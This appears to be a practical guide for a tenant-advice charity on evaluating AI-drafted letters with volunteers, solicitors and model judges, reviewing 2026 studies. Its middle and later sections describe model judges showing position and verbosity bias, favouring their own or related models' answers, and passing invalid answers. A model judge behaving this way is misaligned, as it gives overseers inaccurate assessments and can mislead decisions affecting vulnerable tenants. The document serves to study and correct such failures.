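The extra details in a draft need a different check. A volunteer takes one sentence, finds the passage that should support it and checks whether the two match. If the draft gives the tenant 14 days from receiving the notice and the guide gives 14 days from the date printed on it, a careful reader will see the difference without knowing the law.

Only some sentences need checking. Liang and colleagues checked those about rules, rights, deadlines, amounts, remedies and next steps, where an error could change what the tenant does. For each answer, they asked whether the cited material exists in the collection, applies to this kind of tenancy and supports the claim. A volunteer can check the first and third points. The second is harder because a genuine, clear passage may concern a lodger when the enquirer is a tenant.

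Raters also have to check the same claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) let experts pick five to eight central claims from each long research report, and the experts often picked different claims from the model judge. Agreement rose to between 69% and 75% when both looked at the same claims. At the charity, one volunteer can underline the claims in every draft before two others check them.

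Evidence that lay people do this well is limited. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), paid online workers rated summaries for consistency, among other qualities. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings agreed with the experts' at −0.35, while one model judge reached 0.65. Comparing one sentence with one paragraph should be easier than scoring a whole summary, as those workers did, but the charity should test this by having two volunteers check the same 20 drafts before it relies on either volunteer.

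The method cannot detect omissions. If a tenant mentions bailiffs in the last line and the draft ignores them, every sentence in the draft may still be fully supported. Checking the draft against the list of required points reveals the omission only if the person who wrote the list noticed the bailiffs. A missing condition is harder to see. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, describes an answer from GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, that based entitlement on pension income when it depends on total taxable income. The assistant later pointed to the right guidance, but a reader might have stopped after the opening statement.

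GOV.UK Chat draws only on official guidance. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, based on assessments by both subject experts and automated tools, up from 76% in the earliest test. Tax specialists who ran a smaller test found the assistant less reliable on tax questions.

The check also depends on the source being current and complete. A sentence can match a guide that went out of date last month. The Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that Citizens Advice found the approved sources behind Caddy, its assistant for advisers, did not always cover specialised welfare and debt cases. The charity should write the date of the last legal review on each guide and, before scoring starts, ask the law centre whether anything has changed since.

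### Blind side-by-side comparison by staff

Once the factual checks are done, volunteers can judge whether a tenant would understand the letter and feel able to act on it, which is what they know best. They see two drafts for the same enquiry, without the candidates' names and in the same font and layout, and choose the one they would rather send or declare a tie. Each candidate should appear first half the time. Three candidates make three pairs per enquiry, so 30 enquiries need 90 comparisons, or about three hours at two minutes each.

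People find comparing easier than scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers assessed legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The rankings from their side-by-side choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their scores on detailed rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring with a rubric took 4.74.

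The charity still has reason to keep its criteria despite this result. The researchers varied quality by telling the model how much depth, precision and nuance to show, and did not plant legal errors. A lawyer's preference for the more polished of two letters doesn't show whether either is safe to send. *JudgmentBench* recommends rubrics where people need to know why an answer fell short, and the charity needs to know because one kind of error rules a candidate out.

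The preferences are also more useful in bulk than one at a time. Hwang and colleagues found that experts' overall preferences were suited to ranking whole systems, but were a poor guide to single answers or to particular qualities such as relevance. If volunteers prefer B's draft in 50 of its 60 comparisons, B probably writes clearer letters, but any one of those comparisons is weak evidence.

Some advice organisations score drafts by how much editing they need. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the debt charity Money Advice Trust, reports a trial with more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes' work. Those letters summarised a conversation, so an adviser could compare them with the advice already given. A reply to a new enquiry can't be checked that way, so a draft that seems to need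 no editing may contain an error that nobody noticed.

### Six hours of a solicitor's time

Suppose the law centre lends the charity a housing solicitor for six hours. At an ambitious three minutes an answer, she can score 120 drafts, half of the total. If she spent as long on each answer as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent on a rubric, she would finish about 76, although their documents were more complex than a letter to a tenant. The charity should shuffle the drafts beforehand, so that stopping early doesn't leave out one kind, and time her first ten.

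The solicitor needs the enquiry, the draft without the candidate's name and the relevant page of the guide, but not the volunteers' verdict. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), which compared a model's exam script with a top human examinee's, gave its graders a similar pack. It didn't tell them which script was whose, and asked them to check that cited authorities existed and were relevant. The solicitor answers yes or no to each of the charity's three criteria, marks any other error that could harm the tenant and adds a line explaining each failure.

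Volunteers can fail drafts that plainly contradict the guide, so sending her those would waste her time. She should see the drafts they are unsure about: those where two volunteers disagree, no guide supports a claim, a passage may not apply to the tenant, or the question falls outside the guides. If there are 60 of these, she has time to review 60 others.

The other 60 should come at random from the drafts that volunteers passed, 20 from each candidate. Checking only suspicious drafts would miss the errors that fooled the volunteers. The invented results below show why this matters.

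| Candidate | Failed by volunteers | Unsure drafts | Unsure drafts the solicitor failed | Passed by volunteers | Failures in a random 20 of those | Estimated faulty drafts out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 14 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| B | 16 | 24 | 7 | 40 | 1 | 25 |
| C | 18 | 22 | 9 | 40 | 1 | 29 |

For candidate A, the solicitor failed 4 of the 20 drafts (20%) sampled from the 60 that volunteers had passed. That rate suggests volunteers missed 12 failures among the 60. Adding the 6 drafts that volunteers failed and the 6 that they were unsure about and she failed gives an estimated total of 24 failures.

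Without the random sample, the charity would have counted 12 faulty drafts for A, 23 for B and 27 for C, and A would have looked about twice as good as B or C. With the random sample included, A and B are level. The difference between four failures and one in samples of 20 could easily be luck, so the charity has not shown that A's errors are harder to spot, but it can no longer claim that A is better. The candidate with the most persuasive writing benefits most when non-experts do the scoring, and the random sample is the only part of the evaluation that can reveal this. The 60 verdicts from the random sample can also help to correct a model judge later.

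A seventh hour of the solicitor's time would be best spent before the test, listing what a good reply must contain for each of the eight held-back enquiries that the guides don't answer. Volunteers can then score all 24 drafts themselves and reuse the lists for the next model.

### When two qualified raters disagree

Experts disagree more than outsiders expect, and how much depends on the question. The two legal experts who scored tenancy answers for Liang and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chi and colleagues' clinically trained raters reached 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the writer's account. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts gave the same verdict on just 55% of pairs of research reports. Much of that disagreement was mild, with one expert declaring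 a tie and the other picking a winner.

If the law centre can spare a second solicitor for two hours, she should score 40 of the same drafts without seeing the first one's verdicts. Suppose both pass 30, both fail 4 and they split on 6, three each way (invented figures). Their raw agreement is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Each has passed 33 drafts, so chance alone would produce the same verdict about 71% of the time, and

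kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

Agreement of 85% therefore looks better than it is, because most drafts were easy passes.

The charity should keep both sets of original verdicts and ask the solicitors to talk through the six drafts, because averaging the verdicts would hide why they differ. One solicitor may have missed a line. If the solicitors read a criterion differently, the charity should rewrite it and rescore the affected drafts. If the answer depends on a fact the tenant left out, a good draft should have included a question about it. If the law is unsettled, a draft should make that clear and refer the tenant to the law centre, whichever solicitor's view it favours.

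The solicitors will still disagree on some drafts. For errors that could lead to a tenant losing their home, the charity can fail a draft if either solicitor fails it, as long as it applies the rule to every candidate. For the rest, it can rank the candidates twice on the shared drafts, once with each solicitor's verdicts. If the same candidate comes first both times, the disagreement does not affect the choice. If different candidates come first, the charity should treat them as tied on legal accuracy and decide on correction time or price.

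## How far language models can be trusted as judges

A model judge could score all 240 of the charity's drafts in minutes, while a solicitor could review at most half of them in six hours. Studies from 2026 suggest that a good model judge can answer narrow, well-defined questions about as consistently as trained people. Model judges are much less dependable when they rate overall quality, and some favour an answer because of where it appears or which model wrote it.

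### What a judge receives and returns

The charity's prompt to a model judge would contain the tenant's message, the candidate's draft, the relevant guide and a criterion from the rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes prompts for the main evaluation formats. In the format closest to the charity's needs, the judge reads one criterion at a time and returns only "true" or "false". If a criterion has several parts, the draft has to satisfy all of them.

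A judge can also check a whole rubric at once or give a single score, such as a mark out of five. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and picks the better one. Pombal and colleagues run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the judge picks different winners.

Any of these formats can include a reference answer. The judge then mostly compares two texts instead of relying on what it learned in training.

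### Calculating kappa

The general formula for Cohen's kappa, which put the two solicitors' agreement at 0.48, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. In an invented example, the solicitor and a model judge score the same 100 drafts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
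| Solicitor passes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Solicitor fails | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 of the 100 drafts (76 + 6), so pₒ is 0.82. By chance, both would pass a draft 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so pₑ is 0.74. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or 0.31.

The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the judge passed 14 of the 20 drafts that the solicitor failed. A judge that passed everything would agree with her 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0. But when both raters pass nearly every draft, a few disagreements bring kappa close to zero even though they agree on almost all of them, so the table of counts is worth checking too.

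### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest recent test of model judges. The researchers ran 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. Their three benchmarks all use pairs of answers, but differ in what counts as a correct verdict.

| Benchmark | What the judge has to identify | Pairs | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
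|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | The answer that expert raters preferred, or a tie | 2,391 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | The answer that is objectively correct | 350 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| RewardBench | The answer labelled as the better of the two | 2,981 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The choice of judge matters most on JudgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa and Mixtral 8x22B the lowest. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so it was relatively good at predicting what people like but poor at recognising what is correct. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark. A charity that wants to catch wrong deadlines should give more weight to the JudgeBench results than to those from the other two benchmarks.

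A higher price didn't guarantee a better judge. Kimi K2.5 reached a kappa of 0.72 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.4, although Kimi charged about a quarter as much for input text. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several judges, including these two, to keep the comparison even. The scores and ranking might change with reasoning on. Newer models have also replaced many of the 21, so the spread between judges is now more useful than which ones scored highest.

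A newer judge isn't necessarily better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four sets of human-labelled answers. No release was reliably more accurate than the one before it. Among judges of different sizes from the Qwen3 family, the only robust gain came from replacing the smallest model with the next one up. A score can change when the judge does, even if the answers stay the same, so the charity has to use one judge version for all three candidates.

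### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement makes judges look far better than they are. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, and write that 80% to 85% agreement on three equally common labels (first answer, second answer or tie) corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

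The arithmetic doesn't support this. If people use the three labels equally often, chance agreement is one in three, whatever mix of labels the judge uses. Agreement of 85% would then give

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

An agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement is about 71%. Chance agreement can be that high when one verdict dominates, as it did for the two solicitors. Two raters with the same mix of verdicts agree by chance least often when that mix is even, contrary to the paper's claim that evenly balanced labels raise chance agreement.

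The two numbers more likely differ because they cover different items. The raw agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include all three labels. For example, a third of the pairs might be ties. A judge that matches people on 85% of the other pairs and about a quarter of the ties would then match them on 65% of all pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.48. This is an inference from the published figures, but it fits them well.

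RewardBench, whose labels include no ties, provides a check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 95.6%, which should give a kappa of 0.91 if the two labels are equally common. The reported kappa is 0.90.

Kappa is still the better number to ask for, but the MT-Bench gap probably arises because judges are fairly good at picking a winner when people see one and poor at recognising when two answers are equally good. It doesn't mean that nearly half of a judge's apparent skill is luck. A charity that used such a judge could get a clear ranking of models whose drafts its volunteers can't tell apart.

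### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

Repeating a judgement doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be useless but perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency when it judged the same pairs again, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, yet they had the two largest position biases in the study.

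The exact size of the bias is doubtful. When the judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, so only verdicts that change with the order can add to the bias. In a separate test on the same benchmark, Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the order changed. If it never declared a tie, its bias could be at most half of that, about 0.095. The published figure is 0.192, which probably also reflects ties or some other feature of the calculation.

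The share of verdicts that change is easier to interpret and supports the same conclusion about Qwen 3 8B, whose rate rose to 36.7% on JudgeBench. It also reveals inconsistency that the average misses. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed 18.1% of its MT-Bench verdicts, presumably because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed under 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and about 2% on JudgeBench.

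Stronger judges tend to be more consistent, but some still change their verdicts too often for the problem to be ignored. In tests by Yang and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers, compared with 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

Having the model judge each pair of drafts twice, once in each order, doubles the cost but turns most errors caused by draft order into ties. Scoring each draft separately against yes-or-no criteria avoids these errors because the model sees only one draft at a time.

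### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their content. Norman and colleagues found almost none in 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. By contrast, Norman and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which such effects accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts.

That result comes from one set of pairwise instructions on one benchmark, and the paper warns against applying it more widely. The correlation is also surprisingly low, given that better answers are often somewhat longer and even a fair judge might show some correlation with length.

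Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by adding the same harmless padding to answers, making them longer but no better, and still found an effect. On their scale, verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The two studies used different judges, benchmarks and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Length is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2023, but the charity should still leave checking length to the automatic word count.

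### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from itself or its own model family. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. Pombal and colleagues therefore used tasks where a program can check the answer, and counted how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met. They divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

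Clear criteria did not eliminate the bias. On programming tasks, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. Difficulty explained part of this, because a strong model tends to fail on problems that are also hard to judge. When the team grouped the problems by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in every group where GPT-5 had failures to judge. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant.

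The effect of self-preference on a final score is easier to see on HealthBench, which scores medical chat answers against criteria written by people. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The two Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. The judges were compared with a majority vote of five models, not a panel of doctors, so GPT-5's answers may have deserved some of the extra points.

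On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger on criteria that penalise an answer for doing something wrong, and on criteria about emergency referrals, than on criteria about accuracy. The charity has both kinds of criteria, since its rent rule penalises an error and its same-day rule is about urgent referrals. In the team's tests of simple instructions, pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than yes-or-no criteria did.

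Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most published measurements of self-preference are too high. A model that got a question wrong will often struggle to judge any answer to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still voted for the wrong answer. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference could be explained this way.

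The remaining self-preference varied between judges. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B was almost as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer as for its own. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 65.4%, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The study tested only pairwise comparisons, and most of its judges date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-5's bonus on HealthBench would remain after the same control.

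Self-preference therefore seems to be real but smaller than early studies implied, and it varies a great deal between judges. A bias of a few points could still reverse a close contest. The simplest precaution, as when generating test cases, is to use a model from a company that makes none of the candidates. This helps less if a candidate was trained on the judge's output, because judges can favour such models too, according to earlier research noted by Pombal and colleagues. Open-weight models like candidate C are sometimes trained this way, and a buyer may be unable to find out.

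### When judges match people

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence in favour of model judges. In its benchmark, models propose formulas to explain scientific data, and GPT-5.4-mini scores the results. The judge can run the proposed formula as code. For one score, it answers a yes-or-no checklist about whether the formula behaves sensibly, such as whether it ever predicts a negative mass. For another, it compares the formula with the correct one and picks one of five defined levels.

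Five researchers with scientific training scored a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names. On 892 checklist items, the judge agreed with the majority of the experts 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On the five-level score, the judge picked the same level as the experts only two-thirds of the time but was within one level 98.5% of the time. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones was 0.84, near the middle of the experts' range of 0.74 to 0.90.

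The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the majority verdict of five people is steadier than any one person's, and so easier to agree with. The sample also contained similar numbers of good and bad answers, which usually gives a higher kappa than a set where almost every answer passes. Even so, a small model did this work nearly as consistently as the experts.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) found similar agreement on a simpler question, whether a model had refused or helped with a request that involved research misconduct. On 1,000 responses, GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.857 with the consensus of three people and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.868, while pairs of people had kappas of 0.852 to 0.894. Self-preference was also very small. GPT-5.5 recorded refusals by OpenAI's models about one percentage point more often than Claude did.

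### When they do not

The result was much worse for legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights using three prompts, one of which set out an expert's step-by-step method. Three senior law students and three model judges scored the assessments of 22 cases against the court's own reasoning. They recorded whether each of four legal steps was present and rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the assessment dealt with it.

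On thoroughness, the judges' scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for several raters and graded scores, was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the students. A charity that ran three judges could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that they were right.

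The students' figure is low because nearly all their ratings were fours and fives, which left little variation to agree about, even though their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. This also limits how well any judge could match them. Under a standard formula for the reliability of averaged ratings, even a perfect judge would have had a correlation of only about 0.48 with the students' average. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is therefore not as poor as it looks, but it is still too weak for the model to replace the students.

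The judges seem to have done far better on whether each step was present, matching the students 96% to 98% of the time. But the students marked a step as present in about 98% of cases, so a judge that marked every step as present would have done equally well. The match rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether a judge can detect a missing step, which the charity needs when a draft leaves out the bailiffs.

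All three judges and all three students ranked the three prompts in the same order, with the expert's method first. This result is more encouraging for an organisation that only has to choose between options. Judges' scores, like the volunteers' preferences, may be more reliable taken together than individually, although it is fairly easy to agree on the order of only three prompts.

### What separates success from failure

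The studies use different statistics, so the figures below are only roughly comparable between rows. The two rows from Yang and colleagues give figures for the best judge on each dataset.

| Study | Verdict | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, scientific laws | Yes or no, from a checklist | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues, research misconduct | Helped or refused | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.87 |
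| Yang and colleagues, general answers | Better of two | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Yang and colleagues, technical support | Three levels | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Raina and colleagues, human rights | Thoroughness from 1 to 5 | 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.33 |

Judges agreed most closely with people when the verdict depended on something definite in the text. Two careful readers will usually agree on whether a formula can go negative or whether a reply helps with a request, but not on how thoroughly a paragraph deals with proportionality. When people disagree, as in the technical support data, a judge can match them as well as they match each other and still be of little use, because there is no settled verdict to match.

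However, a model may judge poorly even where people agree closely. People agreed most closely on the general answers, and the best judge was well behind them. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a starker case, in which models judged whether a program had correctly decided that two database entries referred to the same thing. Ravideshik and Kejriwal, working separately, agreed closely on a sample (kappa 0.902). But when the models could see the program's decision, their ability to separate right decisions from wrong ones ranged from fairly good to worse than guessing. The same models did very well on entries with distinctive names when they decided for themselves without seeing the program's decision.

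Scoring a decision is a different task from making one, but a confident statement in a draft, such as "you have 14 days", could sway a judge in the same way. The charity can ask the judge to work out the deadline from the guide and the tenant's message before it sees the draft, then use a simple program to compare that date with the one in the draft.

A reference answer helps when the judge has to check for a specific fact, but it doesn't make a vague question precise. The judges in the human-rights study were given the court's own reasoning, yet their ratings were only weakly related to the students'. None of these studies varied the type of question, the reference and the level of human agreement separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

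The charity's deadline criterion is the best suited to a model judge, because the answer is in the guide and two volunteers would rarely disagree about it. The rent criterion is nearly as clear. The same-day criterion is riskier because it depends on one line in a long message, so a person should read all 36 of those drafts regardless of the model's verdict. Tone and clarity are better left to the volunteers.

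The judge's errors also matter more if they affect some candidates more than others. A judge that misses a tenth of the wrong deadlines from every candidate makes all three look slightly better than they are but probably doesn't change their ranking. If it mainly misses errors in candidate A's fluent prose, it will make A look like the best choice, as the volunteers did before the solicitor's random sample.

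## Checking and correcting a model judge on your own cases

Published agreement figures don't show how often a model judge will miss a wrong deadline in the charity's own drafts. To find out, the charity has to compare the judge's verdicts with a solicitor's on the same answers. It can then use the judge's error rates to correct the judge's scores on answers that no solicitor has read. The correction is simple, but it can give badly wrong results when the charity uses it to compare two models.

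A judge is hardly worth this trouble for the 240 drafts in the main test, because volunteers can score those by hand. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends combining people and a judge only when there are too many answers to score by hand and people largely agree on the right verdicts. If the charity wanted a more precise comparison of A and B, it could add 500 old enquiries from its inbox. A judge would reduce the time spent scoring the answers, but the charity would still need about 17 hours to remove personal data from the enquiries, at two minutes a message.

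### Writing the judge's prompt and freezing it

The charity needs a set of answers with verdicts it can trust. Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* has the expert mark each answer pass or fail and explain why, in enough detail for a new employee to understand. Some of these explanations then go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. When Husain helped the software company Honeycomb test a tool that writes database queries, the judge's prompt included an expert's comments on good and bad queries.

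A judge will seem more accurate than it is if the charity tests it on answers whose verdicts are already in its prompt, so the labelled answers have to be split. *AI Evals* suggests labelling 100 to 200 answers for each kind of failure, then using 10% to 20% of them as examples in the prompt, 40% to 45% to refine the prompt, and the rest for one final test. It also recommends having at least 30 passes and 30 failures in both the refining set and the test set. That takes at least 133 labels, so 100 would not be enough.

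The solicitor has already scored 120 drafts for the main test. The charity can use 20 as examples and 100 to refine the prompt. Volunteers were unsure about half of the 120, which makes them useful for developing the judge but harder than ordinary drafts. For the final test, the solicitor therefore scores 100 of candidate A's new answers, chosen at random, which takes five hours at three minutes each.

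While refining the prompt, someone reads every draft on which the judge and the solicitor disagree. If the judge missed something, a clearer instruction or another example may help. If the solicitor made a mistake, she corrects her verdict. An ambiguous criterion needs rewriting, as it would if two solicitors had disagreed. When further changes stop helping, the charity freezes the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and runs the judge on the final 100 answers.

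From then on, the prompt must not change. Arawjo compares even informal tweaks at this stage to cheating, because they fit the judge to the answers meant to reveal its errors. If the result is poor and the charity revises the prompt, it needs newly labelled answers for another final test. It also should not correct the solicitor's verdicts only where the judge disagreed with her. That would remove some of her mistakes but leave the ones the judge shares, making agreement look better than it is.

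### A five-step protocol

Norman and colleagues based their Minimum Viable Validation Protocol on the results of their test of 21 judges. A small organisation can carry out most of the protocol.

| Step | Requirement | What the charity can do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for chance | Report Cohen's kappa beside raw agreement and treat it as the main figure | Calculate it from the solicitor's verdicts |
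| Swap positions | Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure the advantage of coming first | Do this if the judge compares drafts; it needs no human verdicts |
| Repeat | Run the judge at least three times on the same answers | Do this for a small extra charge |
| Cross-validate | Use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness | Look up published results for the judge |
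| Check consistency against bias | If repeated runs agree above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 | Use the results of the swapped and repeated runs |

The repeated runs should use a temperature of 0, which makes the output least random, and the service must not return stored answers. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

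Cross-validation is the step a small organisation can most easily skip. It has no benchmarks of its own, and running public ones takes some technical skill. Cross-validation matters most to people who need a judge for many kinds of work. The charity does only one kind, and 100 verdicts on its own drafts are better evidence about that work than a public benchmark.

A judge's verdicts can be consistent but wrong, even when it scores one draft at a time, so the charity also has to check how many of the bad drafts get a failing verdict.

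Norman and colleagues also warn that companies hosting models can change them without notice. Before scoring a new batch, the charity can rerun the judge on the final 100 answers. If more verdicts change than in the earlier repeated runs, the charity needs to measure the error rates again.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the final test produces these invented results. They are separate from the invented results of the main test.

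| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor passes | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Solicitor fails | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 82% and kappa is about 0.62. Sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, is 54 out of 60, or 0.90. Specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails, is 28 out of 40, or 0.70. Youden's index is their sum minus 1, here 0.60. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to answer quality.

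Judges can be far more lenient than this. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a research summary from the National University of Singapore, reports on 14 models that checked whether feedback was valid. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback.

The open-source tool in AI Eval's *Trusting your judges* treats a judge as trustworthy only if both rates reach 0.90. The charity's judge falls well short on specificity. The solicitor fails 12 of the 66 answers that the judge passes, so the charity can't rely on it to decide which drafts are safe to send without a volunteer's check. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to correct a judge's individual verdicts, but this raised accuracy by only about 4.6 percentage points on average. A less accurate judge is still useful for estimating a model's overall pass rate, because the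 charity can adjust for the judge's errors when it knows how often they occur.

### Deriving the correction

Let t be the true share of acceptable answers. The judge passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones, so the share it passes is

observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

t = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

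In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose the judge now scores the remaining 400 answers from each candidate, and passes 66% of A's and 75% of B's (invented figures again). The corrected rates are

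A: (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 60%

B: (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 75%

The judge had shrunk a true gap of 15 points to 9. If its error rates are the same for both models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's index. With the lenient rates of 96% and 25%, the index is 0.21, so a true gap of 30 points would shrink to about 6.

B's score stays the same because the judge's two kinds of error cancel out at a true pass rate of 75%. The judge wrongly fails 10% of B's good answers and wrongly passes 30% of its bad ones, and each kind of error affects 7.5% of all B's answers. Lee and colleagues use a judge with the same two error rates as their main example. Such a judge's raw scores are too high for models with a true rate below 75% and too low for those above it, so a charity comparing two excellent models would underrate both.

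### How precise the corrected figure is

The specificity of 0.70 comes from only 40 bad answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.82. At 0.55, A's corrected rate would be 47% and B's lead would be 20 points. At 0.82, A's rate would be 67% and B's lead would be 12.5 points. B stays ahead across this range, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the share of answers it passes. For A, the interval runs from about 45% to 75%. The solicitor's 100 verdicts alone put A at 60%, with an interval of about 50% to 70%, so the charity's estimate would be less precise with the 400 judged answers than without them. Scoring more answers with the judge wouldn't solve this, because the error rates would still come from the same 100 verdicts. Even with unlimited judged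 answers, the margin would be about 12 points either way, compared with just under 10 for the solicitor's verdicts alone.

This is common with current judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from a preference arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human verdicts alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

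The formula appeals to the charity mainly because it gives an estimate for B without the solicitor reading any of B's answers. But that estimate is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both candidates.

### When the judge's error rates differ between candidates

Self-preference would break this assumption, and so would anything in B's writing that makes its mistakes harder for the judge to detect. Suppose the judge fails only 50% of B's bad answers, not 70%. Then B's true rate is (0.75 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ 0.40, or 62.5%, and its lead over A is 2.5 points. If the judge fails only 45% of them, B's true rate is 57% and A is the better model. You couldn't tell these cases apart from the judge's scores alone.

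*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction with the same error rates for both models widened that false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie.

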